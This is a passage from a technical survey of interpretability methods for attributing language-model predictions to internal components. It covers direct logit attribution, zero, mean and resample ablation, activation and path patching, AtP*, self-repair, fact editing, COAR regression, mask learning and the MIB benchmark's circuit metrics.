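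The projection worked worse for what a neuron reads, recovering only 7% of the eight tokens that activated a neuron most strongly, against 1.6% by chance. When Oskin replaced the embedding matrix with a table of the average input that each token produces at the neuron's own layer, recovery rose to 58.9%. For what components write, Oskin had more success describing them by the predictions they had contributed to, which gave usable descriptions for 48% of them. The share of support credited to a component correlated at 0.60 with the harm from deleting it. Oskin also wrote a new association into one spare neuron, which moved the target token from rank 578 to rank 1 and raised the model's loss on other text by 0.25%.

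### Fifty-three components or twenty-four thousand

Oskin mainly wanted to know how many components one prediction depends on. A component is one MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels in an attention head, and the model has 46,080 of them. The score is the predicted token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. For each of 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, Oskin ranked the components by their contribution to this score and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total.

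The answer depends on what counts as the total. In the small network, the contributions of 6 and −3 have a net total of 3, and unit 1 alone exceeds 90% of that. Their absolute values total 9, and reaching 90% of 9 takes both units. In Oskin's model the gap was enormous:

| What counts as the total | Median number of components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net of positive and negative contributions | 53 |
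| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values of all contributions | 23,971 |

The reason is that the contributions largely cancel. Those against the predicted token typically added up to twenty times the net, so those in its favour must have added up to about twenty-one times the net. The 53 components therefore account for 90% of the net but only about 4% of the total in the token's favour. The signed count leaves out the remaining favourable contributions and the opposing ones they offset.

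A count like this also needs a cut-off. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that recover formulas from data, found that direct logit attribution selected larger circuits than patching did and that no cut-off had a clear justification. Moving the cut-off for Oskin's signed count from 90% to 80% or 99% changed the count by no more than about a quarter. The choice of unit mattered more, since treating each attention head as one component reduced the count from 53 to 24. Replacing the model's activation function with a sigmoid or softplus, which always rise with their input, also reduced it, to about 35, with little change in quality.

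### Thirteen to break a prediction, eight to rebuild it

A component's contribution alone doesn't establish that it is necessary, so Oskin zeroed the highest contributors at the position being predicted, one more at a time, until the model's answer changed. It changed for 73% of predictions, after a median of 13 components. Removing the same number at random rarely changed the answer. For the other 27% of predictions, the answer stayed the same no matter how many of the components that made up the 90% were removed.

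The sum of the contributions also overestimated the effect of removing them. The predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of that sum, because the remaining components partly compensated, like the backup heads described earlier.

For sufficiency, Oskin kept a small set of components and zeroed all the others at that position. A search found the set in three steps:

1. Start from the components whose removal changed the answer.
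2. If the model no longer gives the same token, find the members that have lost their input and add back the components that supplied it.
3. Once the token returns, drop every member the set can do without.

The median set had eight components. This median covers 115 of the 150 predictions, leaving out the 12% that the token embedding produced by itself and those where the search failed. Eight random components never reproduced the token.

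The eight highest contributors did so only 7% of the time, so direct logit attribution did poorly at finding sufficient sets. The search succeeded because it checked against the known answer at every step. When Oskin started the search from random components, a fifth of the resulting sets shared no member with the original ones, so the sets were not unique. The model also ran normally on the rest of the text, so eight components were enough only when combined with all the computation at earlier positions.

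Zeroing could also make a small set look better than it is, because it removes the components that oppose the prediction. When Oskin kept all the components that the signed count had selected, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with the others set to zero, but in only 5% with average values and 3% with values from another input. To check the smaller sets, Oskin replaced the missing components with the output of a fixed linear map that predicts each layer's update from its input. A related search then needed 18 components, compared with 16 with zeros, so the small sets do not depend on zeroing the rest.

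Oskin repeated the measurements on twelve models from other developers, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These are the medians for some of them:

| Model | 90% of net | 90% of absolute total | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the study | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 124M | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 2 |
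| Llama-3.2 3B | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

Sufficient sets ranged from 2 to 16 components across the twelve, and random sets of the same size never worked. The smallest figures may be too low, because the search succeeded on only 32 of 60 predictions for Qwen2.5 7B and 47 of 60 for Mistral, and the predictions where it failed may well need more components. Some successes were also easy cases. In Gemma-3 1B, a single component was enough for 49 of 134 predictions, and in a related sample the tokens that single neurons produced were mostly punctuation and function words.

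### Parts that get too little credit or too much

Direct logit attribution assigns zero to a part that affects the output only by changing what a later part computes. Suppose an earlier part of the small network supplied the input x₂ = −1. The output doesn't depend directly on x₂, so that part's direct contribution is zero. Without that part, though, unit 2 would compute 8 instead of 3, the score would be 6 − 8 = −2, and the rival would win.

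The direct split also credits copying heads in real models that learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that 14 heads in a Qwen model, and 8 in SmolLM3, accounted for half of the heads' direct effect on which label the model predicted. Many of these were copying heads in the last six layers, which passed on information that earlier heads had collected. Finding those earlier heads takes a separate analysis.

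One remedy is to trace each contributor's input to the components that supplied it, then repeat the process for those components. When Oskin did this, the 53 components grew to 736, or 1.6% of the model. Each step backward assigns shares of credit by dividing by a total. Positive and negative amounts in that total may nearly cancel, and dividing by a number close to zero inflates the shares. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) sets a minimum size for these totals. According to Oskin, that method's rankings were no better than chance without the minimum.

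Late layers tend to get too much credit because their outputs line up more closely with the output matrix. In Oskin's model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half. Oskin's correction factor, the effect of late credit relative to the same amount of early credit, is 0.53 in that test and 0.65 when removing 64 components. The factor doesn't apply to every model, since some of the outside models did not show the same pattern.

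A short list of components can also be a sign of a bad model. Oskin trained the same architecture eight times from different random starting points, and three runs went badly. In the worst, a single component supplied 90% of a typical prediction, and removing it changed the answer. This model was the easiest to explain by the signed count, but it was also the worst at predicting text. Its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 39.5, compared with 19.0–19.7 for the successful runs.

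### Whether opposing contributions belong in the explanation

The counts are small only because they exclude the contributions that cancel. Oskin justifies this by arguing that those contributions are mostly a by-product of moving information between layers and keeping the stream organised. The linear map that is the same for every input accounted for 74% of a typical layer's update by length, or about 55% by squared length.

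Oskin also looked for parts that specifically hold back a losing token, using pairs of positions with the same last four tokens but different confident predictions. If such suppression decided the prediction, opposition to the losing token should have been unusually strong. In the GPT-2-sized model, the opposition to it was 0.96 times its support, almost the same as for another plausible token (0.97) and slightly less than for a random one (1.02). Five other models gave similar results, so the losing token lost because the winner had more support.

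Opposing contributions are still worth keeping. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later parts erase most of one head's output. If a head writes +5 and a later part writes −5, the pair has no effect on the score, but a list of only the supporting contributions would include the head and omit the later part. The paper recommends testing on prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

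Some heads specialise in suppression. Jantsch and colleagues give the example of "negative name mover" heads, which lower the model's score for the correct name when it completes sentences like "Mary gave the apple to". Oskin's averages over ordinary text don't rule out that a few such heads matter on particular tasks.

In the small network, a list of only the parts that support the chosen answer would leave out unit 2. It would therefore also miss that x₂ helps that answer by keeping unit 2's activation low.

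Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. Oskin explains why a token's logit is above the vocabulary average, and by that measure the losing token in the paired test received 63–84% as much net support as the winner. Explaining why one token beat the other requires the difference between their logits. A part that favours the losing token then contributes negatively, and leaving it out would hide how close the decision was.

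## Removing or replacing parts

To find effects that direct contributions leave out, researchers change a part of the network and run it again, so that everything after that part recomputes. They developed many versions of this experiment on one small task in one small model.

### The indirect-object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary, so the decision score is Mary's logit minus John's. Across 100,000 such sentences, the score averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

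Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together these heads find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. The table lists each head by layer and number, both counted from zero. The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John.

| Role | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
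| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, weakly 0.10 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, weakly 5.8 and 5.9 | Second "John" | Give the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Last word | Pass the signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
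| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Last word | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Last word | Mostly matter once the name movers are gone |

The weights support the label "name mover". Wang and colleagues passed names through each name mover's OV matrix and on to the logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

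### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose we want to remove head 9.9. The replacement values compared earlier (zero, an average, or a value from another input) give three kinds of ablation:

- Zero ablation destroys even the head's average output, which later layers may rely on as a built-in constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation deletes whatever varies across a reference set of texts and keeps whatever is constant.
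- Resample ablation inserts a value that the head really produces on another text, but the result depends on which text one draws, so researchers average over several.

In mean ablation, the reference set determines what information is removed. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, using a separate average for each template to preserve grammatical information.

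Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacement values on one scale. Take a part's values on two contrasting inputs, and let m be their midpoint and Δ the second value minus the first. Replacing the part's value on the first input with v is then a dose of

2(m − v) / Δ.

A unit's original value is a dose of +1, and its value from the other input is a dose of −1. In the small network, unit 1 is 6 on x and 3 on x′, so the midpoint m is 4.5 and the change Δ is −3. Replacing the unit's value with an average of 4 gives a dose of −0.33, and zeroing it gives −3. Zeroing moves the unit twice as far from its original value as swapping in its value from x′. If two studies "remove" the same head in different ways, the doses may be very different.

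### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen second prompt. For head 9.9 it takes three runs:

1. Run the clean prompt, in which John gives the drink, and save every activation.
2. Run a corrupted prompt that is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is now John. Save every activation again.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, but replace the head's output at the last word with its saved value from the corrupted run. The fall in the score is the head's effect.

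This direction, known as noising, tests whether the head's information is necessary. Denoising instead copies the head's clean output into a run on the corrupted prompt, which tests whether that information alone is sufficient to bring back "Mary".

Varying the second prompt can also show what a head transmits. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. The score fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when the new outputs carried the wrong name in the right position, to −0.99 with the right name in the wrong position, and to −3.16 with both wrong. So these heads mainly transmit where the repeated name first appeared, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

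### Total effects, direct effects and paths

The experiments so far measure a total effect, because every later part recomputes after the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with the direct effect, which is measured by changing one part while holding the outputs of all other parts at their original values. Only that part's term in the final residual stream then changes. If the normalisation is also fixed, the direct effect of zeroing a part is the negative of its contribution in direct logit attribution.

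A head can affect the answer even when its direct effect is zero. Duplicate-token head 3.0 writes at the second "John", and only attention can carry information from there to the last word, so all of the head's effect on the answer is indirect.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the effect of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver:

1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt, and save the activations of both.
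2. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Let the MLPs and normalisation recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiver would take in this run.
4. Run the original prompt again with only the receiver set to that value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the score.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the answer. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found the name movers and negative name movers. They then used the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing what those heads copy led them to the duplicate-token and induction heads.

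The 26 heads in the circuit kept 87% of the score when every other head was mean-ablated. If the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make the model fail more often. Inserting "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. With a control sentence that repeated John's name instead, the share was 0.4%.

The circuit did less well on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the scores. They searched for sets of heads that would make the gap as large as possible and found differences of up to 3.09, so the whole model has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

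### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every part at every position. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once.

Let n be a part's activation on the clean prompt, n′ its activation on the corrupted one, and s(n) the score as a function of that activation. The effect of patching is s(n′) − s(n). Near n, the score is approximately a straight line,

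s(n′) ≈ s(n) + (n′ − n) · ∂s/∂n,

so the effect is approximately (n′ − n) · ∂s/∂n. Two forward passes supply n and n′ for every part, and one backward pass supplies every slope.

In the small network, going from x to x′ gives estimates of −3 for unit 1 and +3 for unit 2. Both are exact because the score is linear in the hidden units. The estimate for the first input is wrong because the slope changes partway, which also made gradient times change wrong earlier.

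Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching misses important parts of transformers, and their method AtP* corrects for both.

The softmax in an attention head can make a linear estimate of a patch's effect far too small. Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and its raw attention score for "Mary" is higher by 6. It then gives "Mary" 99.8% of its attention, and the slope of the softmax is close to zero. If patching the query reverses the gap to −6, the attention on "Mary" falls by 0.995, but the linear estimate is a fall of only 0.03. AtP* recomputes the attention with the patched query or key and uses the linear estimate only for the effect of that change on the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

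The other failure occurs when a part's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are −10 and +9, the true total is −1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −10 + 9.9 = −0.1, a tenth of the right size. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This step, called GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation because some passes omit one of the cancelling routes. Reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation.

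Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using real activation patching as the standard. They measured how many runs it would take to find the parts with the largest effects by checking parts in the order each method ranked them. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random groups of parts, and AtP* missed even fewer important parts than plain attribution patching. Most of the gain came from the attention correction when they tested the attention parts of the 12-billion-parameter model on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in.

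GradDrop helped most with a few neurons that the plain estimate had ranked far too low. In two of the three clearest cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop matters less in averages over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend the attention correction alone for attention parts and the plain estimate for neurons.

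### When no single part is necessary

AtP* approximates activation patching more closely, but activation patching can miss parts in the OR case, where either of two parts is enough. Let the score be s = max(a, b), with a = b = 5. Zeroing either part leaves the score at 5, so noising one part at a time would make both look unimportant, even though zeroing both lowers the score to 0. Denoising would start with both parts zeroed, and restoring either one would return the score to 5.

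Gradients do no better here. If b is 4.9, the slope is 1 for a and 0 for b. Attribution patching toward zero then predicts that removing a would lower the output by 5, when it would actually lower it by 0.1. It also predicts that b has no effect.

GPT-2 small has some redundancy. Wang and colleagues could remove any single MLP except the first and the model still did the task well, but removing all the MLPs after the first made it fail. When they removed all three name movers, the score fell by only 5%, because the backup name movers made up for most of the loss.

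Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated this on their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, where removing the name movers lowered the score by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of their individual effects. Gong and colleagues also prove that no measure computed from a part's activation, slope and individual removal in the intact model can always distinguish an idle backup from an irrelevant part. In the max example with b = 4.9, b has a slope of 0 and an individual effect of 0, just like a part that isn't connected to anything.

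To fix this, they measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the example, b's effect grows from 0 to 4.9 once a is removed. This takes two runs per candidate head, plus two shared by all of them.

They tested how well each method separated the eight known backups from the other heads. The measure is the chance that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so guessing scores 0.5:

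| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP* (GradDrop) | 0.665 |
| Growth after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave a score of only 0.40, so the method was picking up backups for the name movers in particular. Much of the improvement came from comparing results before and after the removal. AtP* scored 0.938 when Gong and colleagues applied it in both conditions and took the difference. The weakness of this approach is that someone must already know which parts to remove.

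### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off activations. McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain every case.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after. If later layers simply depended on the replaced layer, the total damage should have been at least as large as that layer's direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. For example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer. They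 named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer that promoted it was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, the size of its direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

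Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) removes single attention heads instead and uses ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. It defines self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

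Many late heads showed self-repair on average, but the average repair was never complete. Self-repair also varied so much from token to token that a head's average is a poor guide to any particular prediction. On some tokens, the model did better without a head that had been contributing to the right answer.

Perhaps 30% of this self-repair came from normalisation, because removing a head usually lowers the final divisor and so enlarges every remaining contribution. How often this happens also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its contribution was largest, the remaining contributions grew on 91% of tokens when the head's output was resampled, 99% when it was replaced with its mean and 100% when it was set to zero.

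### Backups that switch on and counterweights that let go

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair comes mostly from parts that were already opposing the removed part, rather than from a response to the damage. Suppose one part adds 5 to the score and a later part always adds −0.6 times the first part's output. The score is 5 − 3 = 2. Removing the first part also removes the −3, so the score falls by 2 instead of 5. By Rushing and Nanda's definition that is a self-repair of 3, although no part switched on in response to the removal.

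Varying the strength of a signal can distinguish the two accounts, which a single removal can't. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They varied the strength of those neurons' signal and measured the contributions of 81 later directions, some of them neurons and others singular directions. The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the signal's strength, 52 moving against the main neurons and 16 moving with them. Straight lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, accounting for 65–91% of the variation depending on the model.

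This is good evidence against a sharp switch in those directions, though a gentle curve might fit equally well. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere. On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights, and the other three did not clearly do so.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M were removed one at a time, the backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copied tokens almost stopped suppressing them. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not make the backups contribute more, so their response isn't just a reaction to losing that input.

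Layers also commonly oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output. This pattern can't account for the backup name movers in GPT-2, which was one of the two families without it.

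The difference determines which measurement to trust for attribution. In the counterweight example, the small effect of removal correctly shows how little the score depends on the part, so the contribution of +5 is misleading. With an idle backup, the effect of removal is misleading, and the contribution correctly identifies the part the network used on this prompt.

### Locating a fact and editing it

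In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where a model stores a fact, and so to decide which weights to edit. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. It adds random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Colosseum", so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores one internal state at a time and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Restoring MLPs in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, had an especially large effect. Meng and colleagues then successfully changed a fact by editing the weights of a single MLP in that region.

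Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the success of the edits was related to the tracing results. They edited facts at many different layers and compared how well the edits worked with the tracing effects for the same facts. When the edit replaced one fact with another, the tracing results did not help show which layer to edit. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing was somewhat informative for one of these, which involved making the model give the original answer despite a noised subject. Even there, the edited layer alone predicted success far better than tracing did.

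In the small network, editing one unit can reverse a decision that another unit produced. On x, unit 1 is necessary for the decision and unit 2 is not. But raising the weight of 4 in unit 2 to 6 makes that unit compute 12 − 5 = 7, so the score becomes 6 − 7 = −1 and the decision reverses. In a transformer, many layers can write to the residual stream, so many of them can override an answer produced elsewhere in the network.

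A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited part held the information. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places could change behaviour as effectively as training the whole model.

The location of an edit may still affect how well it lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared edits to parts of a model selected by different methods. Edits to the MLPs that look up a fact held up better under rephrased questions and retraining on the old answer than edits to parts selected mainly for their effect on the output.

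## Learning which sets of parts matter

Adding up the effects of removing each part separately often gives a wrong prediction for removing several at once. When Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2's name movers and backups together, the damage was almost twice the sum of the separate effects.

The sum of the separate effects can also be too high. Suppose a score of 5 depends on two parts. If either part is enough (the OR case), removing one leaves the score unchanged, so the separate effects add up to 0. If both parts are necessary (the AND case), removing either lowers the score by 5, so the separate effects add up to 10. Removing both parts actually lowers the score by 5 in each case. Testing every combination would avoid the problem, but 20 parts already have over a million combinations. Two alternatives are to fit scores to a random sample of combinations and to use gradient descent to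 search for a set that works.

### Fitting scores to random removals

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR (component attribution via regression). For a given image, it has two steps:

1. Set the weights of a random subset of components to zero, run the network and record the score. Repeat this thousands of times with new subsets.
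2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from which components were left in.

The score is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. The regression is

score ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ,

where mᵢ is 1 if component i was left in and 0 if it was removed. The fit chooses b and the coefficients to minimise the squared error over all the runs. Each coefficient wᵢ is that component's attribution, and the predicted effect of removing several components is the sum of their coefficients.

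This is what the regression gives for the two-part examples if all four combinations are equally common:

| Parts left in | OR: actual | OR: predicted | AND: actual | AND: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 6.25 | 5 | 3.75 |
| One | 5 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |

Every part gets a coefficient of 2.5, so the redundant parts in the OR case now get credit. But the coefficients are the same in both cases, so they can't distinguish parts that can substitute for each other from parts that only work together.

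The coefficients also depend on how much each run removes. If every part has a 5% chance of removal, they become 0.25 in the OR case and 4.75 in the AND case, close to the single-removal effects of 0 and 5. But in a large network, removing 5% of the parts can still mean removing a thousand filters at once, which creates many more chances for redundant parts to be removed together.

Shah and colleagues computed attributions for three image classifiers:

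| Network | Training images | Components | Share removed per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

They then removed new random subsets and compared the predicted scores with the actual ones. On ResNet-50, with 5% of filters removed, the average correlation was 0.65. Adding up the effects of single removals, the best of the four alternatives, gave 0.34. Conductance and internal influence did poorly on all three networks. Conductance had worked well for choosing groups of about four filters to disable, but here each run removed 1,136.

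With a correlation of 0.65, a sum of fixed effects explains only about 42% of the variance, so it is still a rough approximation. It remained fairly accurate when the share of parts removed changed. On ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when the test removed 15% of filters instead of the 10% used for fitting.

COAR used more data than single removals, which take only 22,720 runs on ResNet-50. But Shah and colleagues report that COAR still beat the alternatives when it used two to five times fewer runs, which would be 20,000 to 50,000 for ResNet-50.

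They also used the coefficients to edit the network. To make ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", they looked for filters whose coefficients were reliably higher on fence images than on other images. Removing eight of these filters lowered accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. Because the edit removed the filters, it shows directly that the eight were jointly necessary for many correct answers about fences.

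*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) later applied the same kind of test to language models. It scores the sources a model draws on when writing a response. It then removes random sets of sources and checks whether the summed scores correctly rank the sets by the effect of removing them.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* predicts the effects of removing components from a linear graph of how they feed into one another. The paper tested these predictions in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters by cutting off each component's output from either the later attention heads or the later MLPs. Within a layer, the predicted and actual damage had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. This is a strong result for single components, but the experiment did not test whether adding their scores predicts the damage for a set.

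COAR is also of limited use for finding a small circuit, because its runs leave 90–95% of the network in place and so provide little evidence about what the network could do with only 1% of its parts.

### Learning a mask

Mask learning searches directly for small sufficient sets. Each part gets a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the part keeps its own activation, at 0 it takes a replacement value, and in between it takes a mixture of the two. The output changes smoothly with the masks, so gradient descent can adjust all of them together while the model's weights stay fixed. The training loss usually penalises both changes to the model's behaviour and keeping too many parts. After training, researchers round each mask to 0 or 1, and the parts at 1 form the set.

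Each run replaces many parts at once, so the gradient for one part reflects which other parts are already missing, which is the advantage over gradients taken on the intact model. The main difficulty is that the penalty for keeping parts needs careful tuning, and finding a larger or smaller set means training again with a different penalty.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues removed the penalty and trained a single ranking for all set sizes. Their method uses pairs of prompts with different answers, a base prompt and a counterfactual one. It gives each part a learned score u, which starts at zero, and repeats these steps:

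1. Pick a random budget k, from 1 to one less than the number of parts.
2. Turn the scores into masks, α = σ(u + c). The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant c is whatever makes the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, setting each part to α × (the value it computes in this run) + (1 − α) × (its value on the counterfactual prompt). Arora and colleagues call this a soft interchange intervention.
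4. Measure how strongly the model prefers the base answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores so that it prefers that answer more.

The second step smoothly approximates keeping the top k parts. A hard cut-off would give no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the same parts selected. Raising k raises every mask without changing their order, so the top ten parts always include the top five. This nesting is why the method is named after Russian nesting dolls.

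The small network illustrates the first training step, with hidden activations of zero as the counterfactual. With two units, k can only be 1, so both masks start at 0.5. The hidden activations become (3, 1.5) and the decision score is 1.5. The score's slope is +6 with respect to unit 1's mask and −3 with respect to unit 2's, the same values as gradient times value. But the masks must add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other, and only each slope's difference from their average of 1.5 affects the update. Unit 1's slope is 4.5 above the average and unit 2's is 4.5 below it, so unit 1 moves up the ranking and unit 2 down.

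In a larger model, the initial masks all equal the budget k divided by the number of parts, so every part starts the same fraction of the way from its counterfactual value to the value it computes. The fraction depends on the budget, so averaging over random budgets averages the slope along a path, as integrated gradients does. The middle of the path gets the most weight because the sigmoid is steepest there.

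After the first step, the masks differ and low-ranked parts are mostly replaced, so further training can pick up joint effects.

The ranking can still leave out backups. In the earlier example, the score is the larger of a = 5 and b = 4.9, and the counterfactual values are zeros. Here a rises in the ranking from the first step and b never affects the score, so b ends with the same rank as an unconnected part. This is reasonable when searching for a small sufficient set, but a low rank doesn't mean that a part is irrelevant.

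### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark scores circuits

Papers on circuits have often used their own tasks and measures, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make comparison easier. The four tasks in its circuit track are the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Some models can't do some of the tasks, which leaves 12 task-model pairs.

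Each method ranks either the model's components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or its edges, the connections between components. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1% of the ranking, the top 0.2% and so on up to 100%, and sets everything else to its value on a counterfactual prompt. At each size, it calculates

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with nothing kept) / (full model's score − score with nothing kept).

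Here is the calculation for the small network, with zero as the replacement value:

| Units kept | Decision score | Faithfulness | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 1 alone has a faithfulness of 2 because it favours the chosen answer twice as strongly as the full network does. Whether that counts as good depends on the purpose, so the benchmark has two measures:

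- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Higher is better, so it rewards leaving out parts that oppose the answer.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1. Zero is best, so it rewards matching the full model.

Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that promote a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce it.

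Researchers disagree about both measures. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong opposing parts. If the method ranks parts by the absolute size of their effects, its small circuits include those parts, which lower faithfulness. In the table, for example, keeping only unit 2 is worse than keeping nothing. That paper puts its CMD results in an appendix, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD, so results from different papers aren't always directly comparable.

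Arora and colleagues criticise CPR because faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. They also object that large circuits dominate the area, since sizes from 50% to 100% take up half the axis and sizes below 1% take up only a hundredth of it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness reaches 1 once the circuit includes everything.

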